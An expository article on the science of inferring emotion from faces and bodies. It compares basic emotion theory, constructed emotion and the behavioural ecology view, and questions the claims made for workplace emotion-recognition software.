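# Inferring emotion from facial expression and body posture

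## What is observed, what is felt, and how the two are compared

People constantly judge what others feel from how their faces and bodies move, and companies now sell software that attempts to do the same from video. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether these inferences are sound. One camp, usually associated with the American psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that evolution produced a small set of emotions, each with its own characteristic expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Other researchers think facial movements vary so much with the person, the culture and the situation that a face alone is weak evidence of feeling. The dispute matters outside psychology because jurors, psychiatrists, teachers, security officers and employers all act on such judgements.

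Ellen Cushing, who wrote The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, ran MorphCast, a program that analyses the faces of people in meetings, on herself while she talked with her boss. According to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, the program labelled her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient".

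The program labelled a movement of Cushing's face, perhaps a lowering of her brows, as impatience. Most such programs learn from images that human raters have already labelled, so the word is essentially an observer label, the emotion term that people looking at a face choose for it. Cushing's felt state, the emotion she was actually in, may have been impatience, boredom, or an effort to follow what her boss was saying. A camera can record the movement, but the label depends on who is looking, and only Cushing had direct access to the felt state. A researcher who wanted to know what she felt would normally have to ask her.

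Software can correctly detect a facial movement and still infer the wrong emotion from it. In 2026 Tech Brew warned office workers that an employer's software might judge them for a "concentrating-too-hard face", and the worry is reasonable. Lowered brows accompany anger, but *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* (Hopf, Buchheim and colleagues, 2025) also associates them with confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort, triumph and conversational emphasis. A program that labels a worker scowling at a spreadsheet as angry first detects a lowered brow in the pixels, then infers anger from the brow. Psychologists call the second step a reverse inference, meaning reasoning back from an observed movement to the state that caused it.

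### Recording the movement

Electromyography (EMG) is the most sensitive way to measure facial movement. Researchers stick electrodes to the skin over a muscle and record its electrical activity as it contracts, including contractions too slight to see. The measurement doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but people tolerate only a few electrodes on the face at once. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces and feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) counted 123 published EMG studies. The great majority measured between one and six muscles, out of 17 groups on each side of the face, and none recorded faces in everyday life.

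Even an exact measurement of a muscle's activity is not a measurement of a feeling. Researchers have used the corrugator, the muscle that draws the brows down and together, as an index of mental effort and also of negative emotion, as the 2018 review *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* notes. Darwin observed that people frown when they are puzzled, a point that *The face of control*, a 2020 EMG study, takes up. In 2026, *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* reported that corrugator activity rose as hearing-aid users strained to follow speech. It cautioned that this might be a general response to any difficult task, since earlier studies had found the same rise during visual tasks.

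The standard tool for recording visible facial movement is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each corresponding roughly to one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU 4 lowers the brows, AU 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, and AU 12 pulls up the lip corners. Coders train for many weeks, then go through photographs or video frame by frame and note which units appear and how strongly. Agreement between expert coders on a single unit approaches .80, where 1 would be perfect. FACS contains no theory of emotion, so coding AU 4 records that the brows lowered but not why.

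A further claim is that particular combinations of action units express particular emotions. The usual proposal for happiness is AU 6 with AU 12, the Duchenne smile. One widely used version for anger is a scowl, which combines AU 4 with raised upper lids (AU 5), tightened lids (AU 7) and tightened lips (AU 23). The neutral term for any such combination is a facial configuration, and "scowl" is a better name than "angry face" because it leaves open what the person feels. The published lists differ somewhat. Among those Barrett and colleagues compare, one recent list for anger drops the tightened lids and adds a raised chin and pressed lips, and the matching entry for happiness adds parted lips and a dropped jaw. So whether a face counts as a match for anger depends partly on which list the researcher picked.

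FACS-coding the large collections of everyday images that now exist would take people decades, so computer scientists have built programs to do it. On frontal, well-lit, posed faces, the programs that Barrett and colleagues reviewed matched expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time. In a 2017 competition among 38 algorithms on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 per cent, and the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a program's detections that are right with the share of real movements it detects, fell below .65. Most action units are absent from most faces, so a program can achieve high accuracy mostly by marking them absent. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2017, but even a perfect FACS program would output only a list of movements. An emotion detector, meaning software that outputs "angry" or "impatient", also has to make the reverse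 inference from movements to emotion.

No comparable coding system has become standard for the body. FACS has codes for the position of the head and eyes, such as AU 54 for a lowered head and AU 64 for lowered eyes. The configuration that some researchers propose for shame consists of only those two codes. Researchers of facial expression mostly describe the rest of the body in words. In one published table that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, the entry for boredom has codes for drooping eyelids and a tilted head, then a note that the slouched posture and the head resting on a hand are "not scorable with FACS". Other lists describe a straightened back for pride, or a sudden backward shift in the chair for fear. Researchers who code posture and gesture in more detail record which part of the body moved, in which direction, and whether the person held the position.

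### Deciding what someone feels

To find out whether scowls go with anger, researchers need a record of the scowls and an independent measure of who was angry. In a typical experiment, participants look at a photograph or short film clip, or hear a story, that the researchers expect to evoke a particular emotion. They then rate their feelings using a list of emotion words, and the researchers calculate how well the ratings predict the participants' facial movements.

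Those ratings are self-reports, the most common standard of comparison in the field. They come from the only person with direct access to the emotional state, but participants must put a feeling into words and may describe what they believe they ought to feel. Some people have trouble putting any feeling into words, a condition psychologists call alexithymia, and a person can be in an emotional state without noticing it.

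Researchers can also infer emotion from the event that elicits it, assuming, for example, that a person looking at a snake is afraid. This inference relies on the researcher's common sense. An electric shock might produce fear, irritation or curiosity. The problem is especially serious with infants, who cannot report what they feel. In a 1983 experiment, Craig Stenberg, Joseph Campos and Robert Emde gave babies a cookie, took it away, and put it in plain sight but out of reach. The babies scowled when the cookie was taken away but not while it was in their mouths, and the researchers concluded that seven-month-olds can express anger. Although anger is a natural interpretation, the babies could have been confused or just upset, and only the scowl itself pointed to anger in particular. Years later, Campos and his colleagues revised the interpretation and tied the same movements to unpleasantness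 and distress in general.

Another option is to ask observers what a person feels after they watch the person's behaviour, listen to the tone of voice or read a description of the situation. Their answers depend on where they look and what they look for. In 2003 Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen had students observe one another in familiar surroundings, and the students often reported confusion, concentration and worry. A commentary in the same journal, *Confusion, concentration, and other emotions of interest* (2003), objected that the method "undoubtedly exaggerated" how common those states are.

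Bodily measurements have so far not provided an objective way to tell what someone feels, even though instruments can record heart rate, breathing, sweating and brain activity without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers who pooled hundreds of experiments found no set of bodily changes that goes with one emotion category and not with others. In anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotions. Single studies often find a pattern of bodily or brain activity that separates anger from fear or sadness, but other studies find different patterns, sometimes with the same methods and the same kind of participants. In their 2019 assessment, Barrett and colleagues allow that the instruments may be too imprecise. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, published in 2026, still finds little evidence that the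 expressions people label with emotion words predict the physiological responses of the person making them.

Looking for a bodily signature of anger is also circular, because a researcher first needs some angry people, and identifies them by asking how they feel or by doing something that ought to make them angry. Every test of the link between face and feeling therefore rests somewhere on human judgement, whether the participant's, the scientist's or a third party's. Barrett and colleagues conclude that when a study describes observers as "accurate" about an emotion, it has usually measured agreement between two sets of judgements.

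*Author Reply* (2018), by researchers at Caltech and the Sorbonne, recommends treating an emotion as a latent variable, which scientists can't measure directly but infer from several imperfect measures together, much as examiners infer mathematical ability from answers to many questions. If self-report, situation, behaviour and physiology all point to anger, the evidence for anger is stronger than any one of them could provide alone. Researchers still have to decide which measures to include and what to conclude when the measures conflict.

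Much research has avoided the difficulty by leaving out felt states. The most widely used sets of facial expressions contain photographs of people posing, chosen because most viewers labelled them the same way. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) separates three questions that this practice tends to blur: what people's faces do when they feel something, whether observers correctly identify what someone feels, and what observers take a face to mean. Posed photographs can help answer only the third, because the people in them did not feel a corresponding emotion that could be compared with the pose or the label. Tests of commercial software have the same limit. In the 2026 pilot study *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, volunteers posed each target emotion in 30-second blocks. The paper acknowledges that posed faces are "an imperfect surrogate"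 for spontaneous ones and may make the product look better than it is.

### Four criteria

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial configuration must meet to count as the expression of an emotion. Reliability is how consistently the configuration appears when the emotion is present. If scowling is a reliable sign of anger, angry people should scowl most of the time. Specificity is how rarely the configuration appears in other states. If scowling is specific to anger, people who are sad, confused or suffering from indigestion should rarely scowl. Generalizability means that the pattern holds across populations and settings, so a link between scowling and anger in American students watching film clips should also appear in a Tanzanian village and in an office. Validity requires that the person really is in the emotional state. If someone scowls when, and only when, they report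 anger, evidence that does not depend on self-report or other people's judgments should also show that they are angry.

The review takes its cut-offs for reliability and specificity from earlier work. It counts rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. These cut-offs are conventions, and a rate means little by itself. Someone who scowls all day will score perfectly on reliability for anger, because every angry moment will coincide with a scowl. The chance level also varies. Guessing succeeds half the time with two emotions and two faces, but about 2 per cent of the time when observers have 51 configurations to label, so even a low rate of agreement will then be well above chance.

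Studies almost never address validity, and none could settle it at present because there is no independent marker of felt states. It is therefore more a reservation about the whole literature than a test that scowls or smiles have failed. The other conditions are demanding because even a useful sign can fail them. Many medical signs would fail on specificity, including fever, which accompanies hundreds of illnesses but still helps a doctor make a diagnosis. How much an observer learns from a scowl is a matter of probability, and also depends on how common anger is among the people observed.

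Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would produce. The Association for Psychological Science, which commissioned the review, chose five authors from different theoretical camps. Barrett, one of the best-known critics of fixed expressions, calls the scowl "an expression of anger — one among many". Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend characteristic expressions, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial muscle actions and every experience of an emotion. Researchers still disagree about how strong the link between face and feeling is, and whether the variation around it is interference with a common pattern or simply how emotions work.

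## The case that each basic emotion has its own expression

Ekman's side of the dispute is known as basic emotion theory. Its defenders trace it to Charles Darwin, who published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in 1872. Darwin wanted to show that human expressions have precursors in other animals, as his account of evolution implied. He described more than 40 emotional states and covered the body as well as the face. *Emotional Expression* (Keltner, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), a review by proponents of the theory, summarises his entry for joy, which includes clapping, jumping and stamping as well as a smile.

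In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman recalls that he once believed people learn from their culture what a facial configuration means, and that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant captures the differences among emotions. In the late 1960s he and Friesen showed photographs of faces to people in several countries, and later to people in New Guinea who had seen little of the West. The psychologist Carroll Izard did similar work independently. Observers agreed about the faces far more than Ekman had expected, so he gave up both beliefs. He found a better framework in the work of Darwin and of the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who had proposed in 1962 that certain emotions each have a distinctive face and voice.

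The founders disagreed on some points. Izard thought that each emotion appears early in infancy, but Ekman found the evidence unconvincing and did not think the theory depended on the claim. Izard also reported a cross-cultural expression of interest, but Ekman doubted that it differed from paying attention.

### From the event to the face

Ekman calls an emotion "basic" if it is distinct from the others and evolved to deal with a recurring problem of life, such as danger or loss. He expects such emotions to differ in their triggers, bodily effects, resulting behaviour and expression.

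The sequence begins with an appraisal, a judgment of what an event means for the person. Ekman proposes that one kind of appraisal works automatically, within a fraction of a second and often outside awareness, while another is slow and deliberate. Evolution supplies only general themes for the automatic kind, and learning adds the details. For example, the loss of someone important may bring sadness in every culture, but cultures differ in who counts as important.

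The appraisal then starts an affect program, a hypothetical brain mechanism that holds the instructions for one emotion's responses. It sends coordinated commands to the face, voice and body, and to the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. On Ekman's account, blood flows to the hands in anger, preparing the person to fight, and to the large muscles in fear, preparing the person to run. The whole response usually lasts seconds. Because one program drives all of these changes, they should tend to occur together, and a different emotion should produce a different set. The theory therefore predicts that facial expressions are both reliable and specific.

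Nobody has observed an affect program. In 1992 Ekman wrote that he was "reaching far beyond the data" in positing a distinct pattern of brain activity for each emotion, and he hoped that new techniques would reveal the patterns within the decade. The pooled experiments described earlier have not supported the equivalent claim that each emotion has its own pattern of changes in the rest of the body. Some defenders now think the theory may not need affect programs in their original form. *A New, Better BET* (Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff, 2018) keeps the theory's basic ideas but revises its commitment to affect programs.

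The last step is to apply display rules, which are learned norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. Suppose a dinner guest bites into a bad oyster. She appraises it as foul, the program for disgust starts, and her nose begins to wrinkle. But she has learned not to insult a host, so she stops the movement and smiles. Display rules can also strengthen an expression, as when a mourner shows more grief at a funeral than he feels. Ekman thinks traces of a hidden emotion sometimes show anyway, a claim that matters a good deal for workplace surveillance.

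### Display rules and the charge that nothing could refute the theory

Ekman accepts that people often report an emotion and show nothing on their faces. They may be suppressing the expression, deliberately or from habit, or the emotion may be too weak to produce a visible movement, and the threshold may differ from person to person. He expects that recordings from the brain areas that control the facial nerve would show distinctive activity even when the face doesn't move. That prediction is testable in principle, but it is of little use to an observer who can see only the face.

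James Russell, a psychologist who has criticised the theory for decades, agrees that display rules exist, since people in his own society look down at funerals and smile at parties. But he objects when a researcher invokes a rule only because the predicted expression failed to appear. Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues (2015), in *Debate*, set out his argument alongside replies from two of the theory's defenders, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro.

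In the best-known experiment on display rules, American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar facial movements when they watched alone but different ones in a social situation. Ekman concluded that the universal expressions had appeared in private and that cultural rules had altered them in company. Russell points out that the researchers had not specified a rule beforehand, and had no evidence that the Japanese participants followed one that the Americans did not, apart from the absence of the predicted expression. The two groups might equally have felt different emotions in company, or paid attention to different things.

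Russell's criticism of that interpretation of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't make the whole theory untestable. People follow display rules only when they have a reason to disguise an emotion, so the theory implies that people who feel a strong emotion and have no such reason will usually make the predicted face. Researchers can check this, and Russell himself cites field studies of people such as winning athletes, who rarely smiled except when interacting with someone.

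Ekman expects the face and the body's other responses to go together in people who have not "chronically or at the moment" tried to inhibit them. This exception would let him attribute a blank face to a lifelong habit of concealment, even when the person is alone. Researchers could prevent this by asking participants about their habits and rules for showing emotion before the experiment, then predicting who will hide which emotion and from whom.

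Russell's complaint about mixed and weak emotions is harder to answer. The brows go up in fear and down in anger, and he asks what they should do when someone is both frightened and angry. He knows of no version of the theory with a worked-out answer. He also knows of no way to measure the intensity of a whole emotional episode, so a researcher can't say in advance whether it was strong enough to show. Keltner and Cordaro accept that expressions vary a great deal with the person and the context, and they don't use display rules to explain every failed prediction. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, uses display rules mainly to explain why cultures have different "accents" in expressing the same emotion.

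### Why a dependable signal would be useful

Ekman argues that expressions evolved partly because others can infer from them what has happened and what the person making them is likely to do next. For example, someone who sees a companion's disgust at a piece of meat can avoid eating it. Ekman also interviewed people with Möbius syndrome, a congenital facial paralysis, who reported great difficulty forming even casual relationships.

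The benefit to the person making the expression is less obvious. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs compared an animal that reveals its intentions early in a contest to a card player who shows an opponent his hand. By this reasoning, natural selection ought to favour animals that hide their intentions.

Defenders of basic emotion theory respond that expressions evolved in two stages. In the first, facial movements helped the person making them, whether or not anyone was watching. Keltner and colleagues cite experiments in which the widened eyes of fear enlarged the field of vision and sped up eye movements, while the wrinkled nose of disgust reduced the intake of air and anything harmful in it. In the second, observers came to use these movements as information, and selection made them more exaggerated and distinctive, a process biologists call ritualisation.

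The second stage requires that observers' reactions helped the expresser on average. If observers had mostly exploited the information, selection would have favoured faces that revealed less. Keltner and colleagues describe cases in which being readable benefits the expresser. People respond more warmly to someone who blushes after a mistake than to someone who doesn't, and they are more willing to cooperate with people who look embarrassed. Because a blush is involuntary, it is a more credible sign of regret than an apology.

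Ekman used the same reasoning to explain a gap in his theory. He thought that each negative emotion had a distinctive signal, but that amusement, relief and contentment all shared the Duchenne smile. He suggested that our ancestors may have needed to know only that a companion was pleased, not what kind of pleasure it was. The psychologist Richard Lazarus disagreed, arguing that it can matter whether a lover is happy or merely satisfied.

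These arguments make it plausible that expressions evolved as signals of emotion, but don't establish it. Ekman discusses Floyd Allport's 1924 alternative, that people everywhere might learn the same expressions because they have the same early experiences. Every baby spits out bad-tasting food, and could come to make the same face at anything distasteful. Ekman thought this could explain disgust but not the smile. He considered people blind from birth the crucial test, but found no decisive evidence in 1992. Researchers have since studied blind athletes.

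### Expression families

Ekman holds that each emotion has a family of related expressions, though popular accounts of basic emotion theory often give it only one. He compares a family to a musical theme with variations. He and Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, whose theme consists of lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Some members of the family add pressed lips, for instance, and others a square, open mouth. Ekman writes in *Emotion Families* that the variations probably depend on how intense the emotion is, what provoked it, and whether the person is controlling or faking it.

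Grouping expressions into families lets the theory accommodate more variation while remaining testable. Ekman holds that every expression in a family shares its theme, and that the boundaries between families are sharp. A face with raised brows and relaxed lips would therefore fall outside the anger family, even if the person were angry. If angry people often made such faces when they had no reason to disguise their anger, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

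Ekman described his 1992 article as "more of a research agenda than a theory". He considered the evidence strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, and weaker for surprise and contempt. In Ekman (1999), *Facial expressions*, he distinguishes several types of smile, only one of which goes with enjoyment. He thought an inference of emotion was safest when several kinds of response, not "just facial" ones, change together quickly and in an organised way. This advice is especially relevant to software that works from a webcam.

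At other times he made bolder claims. Russell quotes him as writing in 1980 that the face of someone who feels an emotion and isn't disguising it "appears the same no matter who that person is". Critics tend to attack statements like this one, while defenders tend to cite the families. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on an online forum, argues that each side mostly refutes a more extreme view than the other holds. The link between situations and expressions is real but imperfect, so each side can claim that the evidence supports it.

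### The revised theory

In *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says* (2019), Keltner, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Alan Cowen replied to critics who had pronounced the theory dead. They accused those critics of attacking an outdated version, limited to the faces of six emotions. In the current version, an expression is a brief, coherent pattern of behaviour that tends to accompany a particular feeling and shows some degree of similarity across cultures. The theory's defenders also expect expressions to have precursors in other mammals and to go with particular changes in the body.

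Keltner and colleagues count 24 states that people can express in at least one channel, including the face and body, the voice, and touch. Some emotions depend on a channel other than the face. In one experiment, a participant put an arm through a curtain and a stranger tried to convey emotions by touching it. The participant then chose from 13 possible answers. People reliably communicated gratitude this way, although other studies have found no distinctive facial expression or vocal sound for it. The table compares the channels for five emotions, where "yes" means that observers recognised the emotion more often than they would by guessing.

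| Emotion | Face, head or body | Voice | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embarrassment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Love | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pride | Yes | No | No |

Most of this evidence comes from people who were trying to communicate an emotion. In the largest study of production that the review describes, participants in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard stories about 22 emotions and expressed each one without words. About half of a person's expressive behaviour followed a pattern common to all five countries, and about a quarter followed one specific to their own. This is good evidence that people in different cultures share ideas about how to show an emotion on request, but much weaker evidence about what they do when they feel it. Keltner and colleagues acknowledge that few if any studies have tested how well people recognise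 emotions from all the channels together.

The correlations that defenders of this view report for spontaneous expressions are modest. In the 2015 debate, Keltner and Cordaro put the correlation between the predicted facial movements and self-reported emotion at about .25 to .40, which means that one accounts for 6 to 16 per cent of the variation in the other. They attribute part of the weakness to laboratories, where film clips seldom provoke real terror or rage, and to participants' imperfect memory of what they felt. They also concede that the theory must pay more attention to context and to what people intend to communicate, and they treat the link between an emotion and its expression as probabilistic.

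The revision differs from Ekman most clearly on the boundaries between emotions. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, treat emotional responses as points on a map with many dimensions. They ask how many dimensions the map needs, whether the points form separate clusters or blend into one another, and which concepts describe them best. A map with only pleasantness and arousal as dimensions would put fear and anger close together, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

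Cowen and Keltner found 27 kinds of emotion in a 2017 study of how people felt while watching short videos (summarised in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Pinpoint 27 States of Emotion*). Many blended into their neighbours, such as anxiety into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust. In an abstract on the website of Hume AI, a company that Cowen founded, Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Cowen describe the lack of sharp boundaries as "contrary to basic emotion theory". However, the 2017 study mapped reported feelings, and a finer classification of feelings does not by itself make them easier to read from a face.

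### What the revised theory still predicts

The revised theory and its rivals both appeal to evolution. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that both camps largely agree that emotions serve to produce the best reaction to a specific situation. The camps disagree about what the instances of one emotion have in common.

*Facial Expressions of Emotion*, the supplement to the review by Barrett and colleagues, explains that revised versions of the theory allow each emotion many expressions but expect them to vary around a single prototype, which stays the same across situations. The theory of constructed emotion has no such prototype. An employee who goes quiet in anger and a driver who shouts in anger need not share any expression, and the most typical expression of anger can change with the situation. If the revised theory is right, the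 average expression of many angry people should be much the same in every culture and setting, and should differ from the average for fear. Cowen and his colleagues later looked for patterns of this kind in videos from 144 countries.

In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, Andrea Scarantino and Paul Griffiths argue that only some forms of anger or fear are biologically basic, so much of what English speakers call anger need not have a common expression. This narrower position fits the variation in expressions better, but the argument is circular unless researchers can identify the basic forms without looking at the face.

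Keltner and Cordaro also expect expressions to track feelings. Alan Fridlund, who developed the behavioural ecology view, explains facial displays by their effects on other people, without referring to emotion. Keltner and Cordaro reply that what people feel and what they intend usually go together. The two accounts therefore differ only when feeling and intention do not occur together, as when a happy person has no one to smile at. Some evidence links expressions to internal changes. Brief displays of love, such as a Duchenne smile with a tilted head, are associated with the release of the hormone oxytocin, while signs of sexual desire such as licking the lips are not. Keltner and Cordaro also cited a rise in testosterone from the expanded posture of pride, but larger experiments did not reproduce it.

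Finally, they accept that the situation strongly affects how people interpret a face, but call it a "safe bet" that this effect will shrink when observers can see and hear the face, voice and body together, because the combined signal should be more reliable. Fridlund doubts that adding channels will help. With more movements to consider, researchers have to decide which ones belong to the emotion and which come from a display rule or a pretence, and he sees no procedure for telling them apart.

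## The case against fixed expressions: constructed emotions, social signals and appraisals

Suppose a manager is presenting a new timetable, and a colleague across the table lowers her brows and tightens her lips. According to basic emotion theory, she is probably angry, because both movements belong to the theme that Ekman ascribes to every expression of anger. The theory's critics agree that the scowl means something but explain it differently. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author of the 2019 review, argues that the colleague's brain has put together a response to this particular meeting from her past experience, and that nothing in the scowl itself makes it anger. Alan Fridlund treats the scowl as a signal to the manager about what the colleague may do next. The psychologist Klaus Scherer traces each movement to a separate evaluation of what she has just heard.

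### How a brain might construct an emotion

The theory of constructed emotion starts from the general problem that the brain receives signals from the eyes, the ears and the inside of the body but has no direct access to what caused them. An ache in the stomach could come from hunger, illness or dread. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, propose that the brain deals with this uncertainty through automatic, continuous prediction.

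The brain reassembles parts of past experiences that resemble the present situation. Barrett and Lida call these reassembled experiences a category. From them the brain generates several possible plans for action and the sensations each should produce. Signals from the senses and the body then favour the plan that fits best, and this becomes what the person does and experiences. When the signals don't match the prediction, the brain can correct itself, which is how it learns. If the colleague's brain draws on past episodes that she learned to think of as anger, her present sensations and movements become an instance of anger. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* sums up an emotion, on this view, as "the brain's best guess".

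In Ekman's sequence, the colleague judges the timetable to be an offence, and the judgment starts an affect program, which moves her face. Barrett and Lida instead think that her brain is already preparing her body to act, perhaps by raising her heart rate so that she can argue, and that the feeling of anger arises from this preparation. They see her sense that the timetable is unfair as part of the experience and not as its cause.

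Barrett and Lida compare emotions with categories such as food and weeds. A dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet, depending on what someone wants from it. They argue that instances of anger likewise share a purpose and need not share any physical feature. An angry person may want to remove an obstacle, punish someone, win a contest or look powerful enough to avoid harm. Depending on the purpose and the situation, the person might scowl and shout, cry, freeze or laugh. A smile can express anger if it is meant to intimidate. Since the purpose also varies, the theory includes no feature that every instance of anger must have.

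Barrett and Lida take this way of thinking from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, not from his book on expression. Many earlier naturalists thought of a species as a fixed type, but Darwin treated it as a population of varied individuals, in which the differences are real and the typical specimen is an abstraction. Barrett and Lida point out that the average American household in 2020 had 2.53 people, but no actual household did. In their account, each person has as many prototypes of an emotion as there are kinds of situation, rather than the single prototype of the revised basic emotion theory. The best example of fear on a rollercoaster may therefore be a poor example of the fear of accidentally hurting a friend.

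Barrett and Lida reject the charge that this account leaves out evolution. In their view, people inherit a brain that can form abstract categories, but they learn the categories themselves from their culture. Children's brains develop in response to the emotion words adults use around them and the way adults react to what they do. In research they cite, children learned new meanings for facial movements from context in as little as 12 minutes.

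An observer in the meeting who sees only the scowl can't tell whether the colleague is angry. According to Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, people who look at a scowling face may infer sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to avoid company. The theory also predicts that researchers who recorded many of the colleague's angry episodes would find several patterns, each tied to a kind of situation, perhaps silence with her manager and sarcasm with her friends. Another colleague's anger could follow different patterns, particularly if he grew up in a different culture.

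### Valence and arousal

James Russell's account is closely related to Barrett's and begins with two properties of feeling. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels, and arousal is how activated or energetic they feel. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low in arousal, and gloom is unpleasant and low in arousal. Russell calls the blend of the two at any moment core affect. People always have core affect, even when they feel nothing they would call an emotion.

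In Russell's 2003 theory, an emotional episode occurs when someone attributes core affect to a cause and the whole resembles a familiar type such as anger. The colleague may have arrived at the meeting tense and uncomfortable after a bad night. She may experience herself as angry with the manager if she attributes the feeling to his timetable, or may just feel out of sorts if she attributes it to lack of sleep.

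Barrett's own theory originally worked in much the same way. In her 2006 version, the mind turns core affect into an emotion by categorising it. Barrett and Lida now describe valence and arousal as summaries that the brain computes while it regulates the body's use of energy, rather than as the raw material of emotion. They think that thoughts, memories and perceptions also have valence and arousal.

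Many readers have taken constructionists to mean that an emotion is only a combination of valence and arousal. For example, *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* describes the theory of constructed emotion as built on a model that reduces all emotions to these two dimensions. Barrett and Lida call this a mischaracterisation, because they know of no modern constructionist who thinks the two are sufficient. Fear and anger are close together on both dimensions, but they differ in, among other things, what the person is afraid of or angry about and what she is prepared to do. Some emotion detectors output scores for valence and arousal instead of emotion words. Such a score is less specific than the word "angry", but it is still a reverse inference.

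### Whether constructed emotion is testable

If an angry person may scowl, cry, laugh or keep a straight face, it is hard to see what face could count as evidence against the theory. Barrett and Lida write that the existing evidence, including findings that support fixed types, is consistent with their theory and in most cases predicted by it, which does little to ease this worry. They also dismiss as meaningless the question of what makes every instance of fear an instance of fear.

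Constructionists reply that the variation should have a structure. A person with similar goals in similar situations should respond in similar ways, and responses should differ more between people who learned different emotion concepts. If researchers recorded thousands of angry episodes in everyday life and found the same few movements in most of them, whatever the situation, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Barrett has asked her opponents how many meanings one facial configuration can have before they abandon the idea of a prototype. Because both camps expect some variation and some regularity, a fair test requires each to state how much it expects before seeing the data.

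The theory's account of the brain has also drawn objections. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that emotions are states that rewards and punishments produce and that give people goals to act on. He thinks that Barrett puts too much weight on signals from inside the body and neglects reward and punishment. Barrett and Lida do include reward, but only as one of many features that the brain computes. Direct evidence for the theory is also hard to obtain because, as *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* points out, scientists know too little about brain computation to observe how a brain constructs an emotion. Supporters have therefore relied heavily on studies of the meanings of emotion words.

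Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion by using the first to explain bodily states and the second to explain the feelings that arise from them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected this proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They say it misrepresents their theory, which does not split emotion into physical states and feelings. They also say that the two theories are irreconcilable and need different methods of evaluation.

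### The face as a social signal

Fridlund counts Barrett's approach among the attempts to rescue the concept of emotion, which he thinks psychologists don't need to explain facial expressions. He began his career as a follower of basic emotion theory and published with both Ekman and Izard, but he changed his mind, largely because of developments in biology. In the 1950s, researchers treated animal signals as fixed responses to triggers. Later biologists found that signals were flexible and depended on who was present. They explained signals by their effects. A signal benefits the animal that makes it by influencing others, who attend to it because it helps them predict what that animal will do. Fridlund applied this reasoning to people and called the result the behavioural ecology view.

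On the behavioral ecology view, a facial display indicates what a person is likely to do next, depending on how others respond. A scowl means roughly "back off or I'll attack", although in a meeting the attack would probably be a verbal objection. *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (Fridlund, 2015) cites a 1999 experiment in which participants matched faces with descriptions like this one as consistently as with emotion words. People who agree that a scowl means anger may therefore be agreeing about what the person is about to do. *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (Crivelli and Fridlund) compares the emotion and intended-action interpretations of several faces.

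| Facial configuration | Basic emotion theory | Behavioural ecology view |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness | Encourages others to play or be friendly |
| Pout | Sadness | Seeks help or protection |
| Scowl | Anger | Presses the other person to submit |
| Gasp | Fear | Deflects an attack by submitting or preparing to retreat |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | Rejects the way the interaction is going |
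| Neutral face | No emotion, or a suppressed one | Leads the interaction nowhere |

A display's function depends on the people involved, their history and the occasion, so Crivelli and Fridlund don't intend the last column as a new list of fixed meanings. Trobriand Islanders, for instance, regard the gasping face as a threat.

A display can influence others whatever the person making it feels. A seething employee may smile to appease an overbearing manager. Fridlund gives the example of a furious accusation of infidelity, which could come from someone who is devastated, or from someone who is thrilled because it diverts attention from their own affair. He also rejects the idea that a smile is genuine only if the smiler is happy. A car salesman may be delighted while he cheats a customer. The customer needs to know whether the smile predicts fair treatment, and people learn from experience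 whose signals are reliable.

Fridlund thinks the facial movements that Ekman reads as traces of a hidden emotion come from a conflict between intentions. The colleague may want to resist the timetable but also stay on good terms with her manager, so her face shows a little of both intentions.

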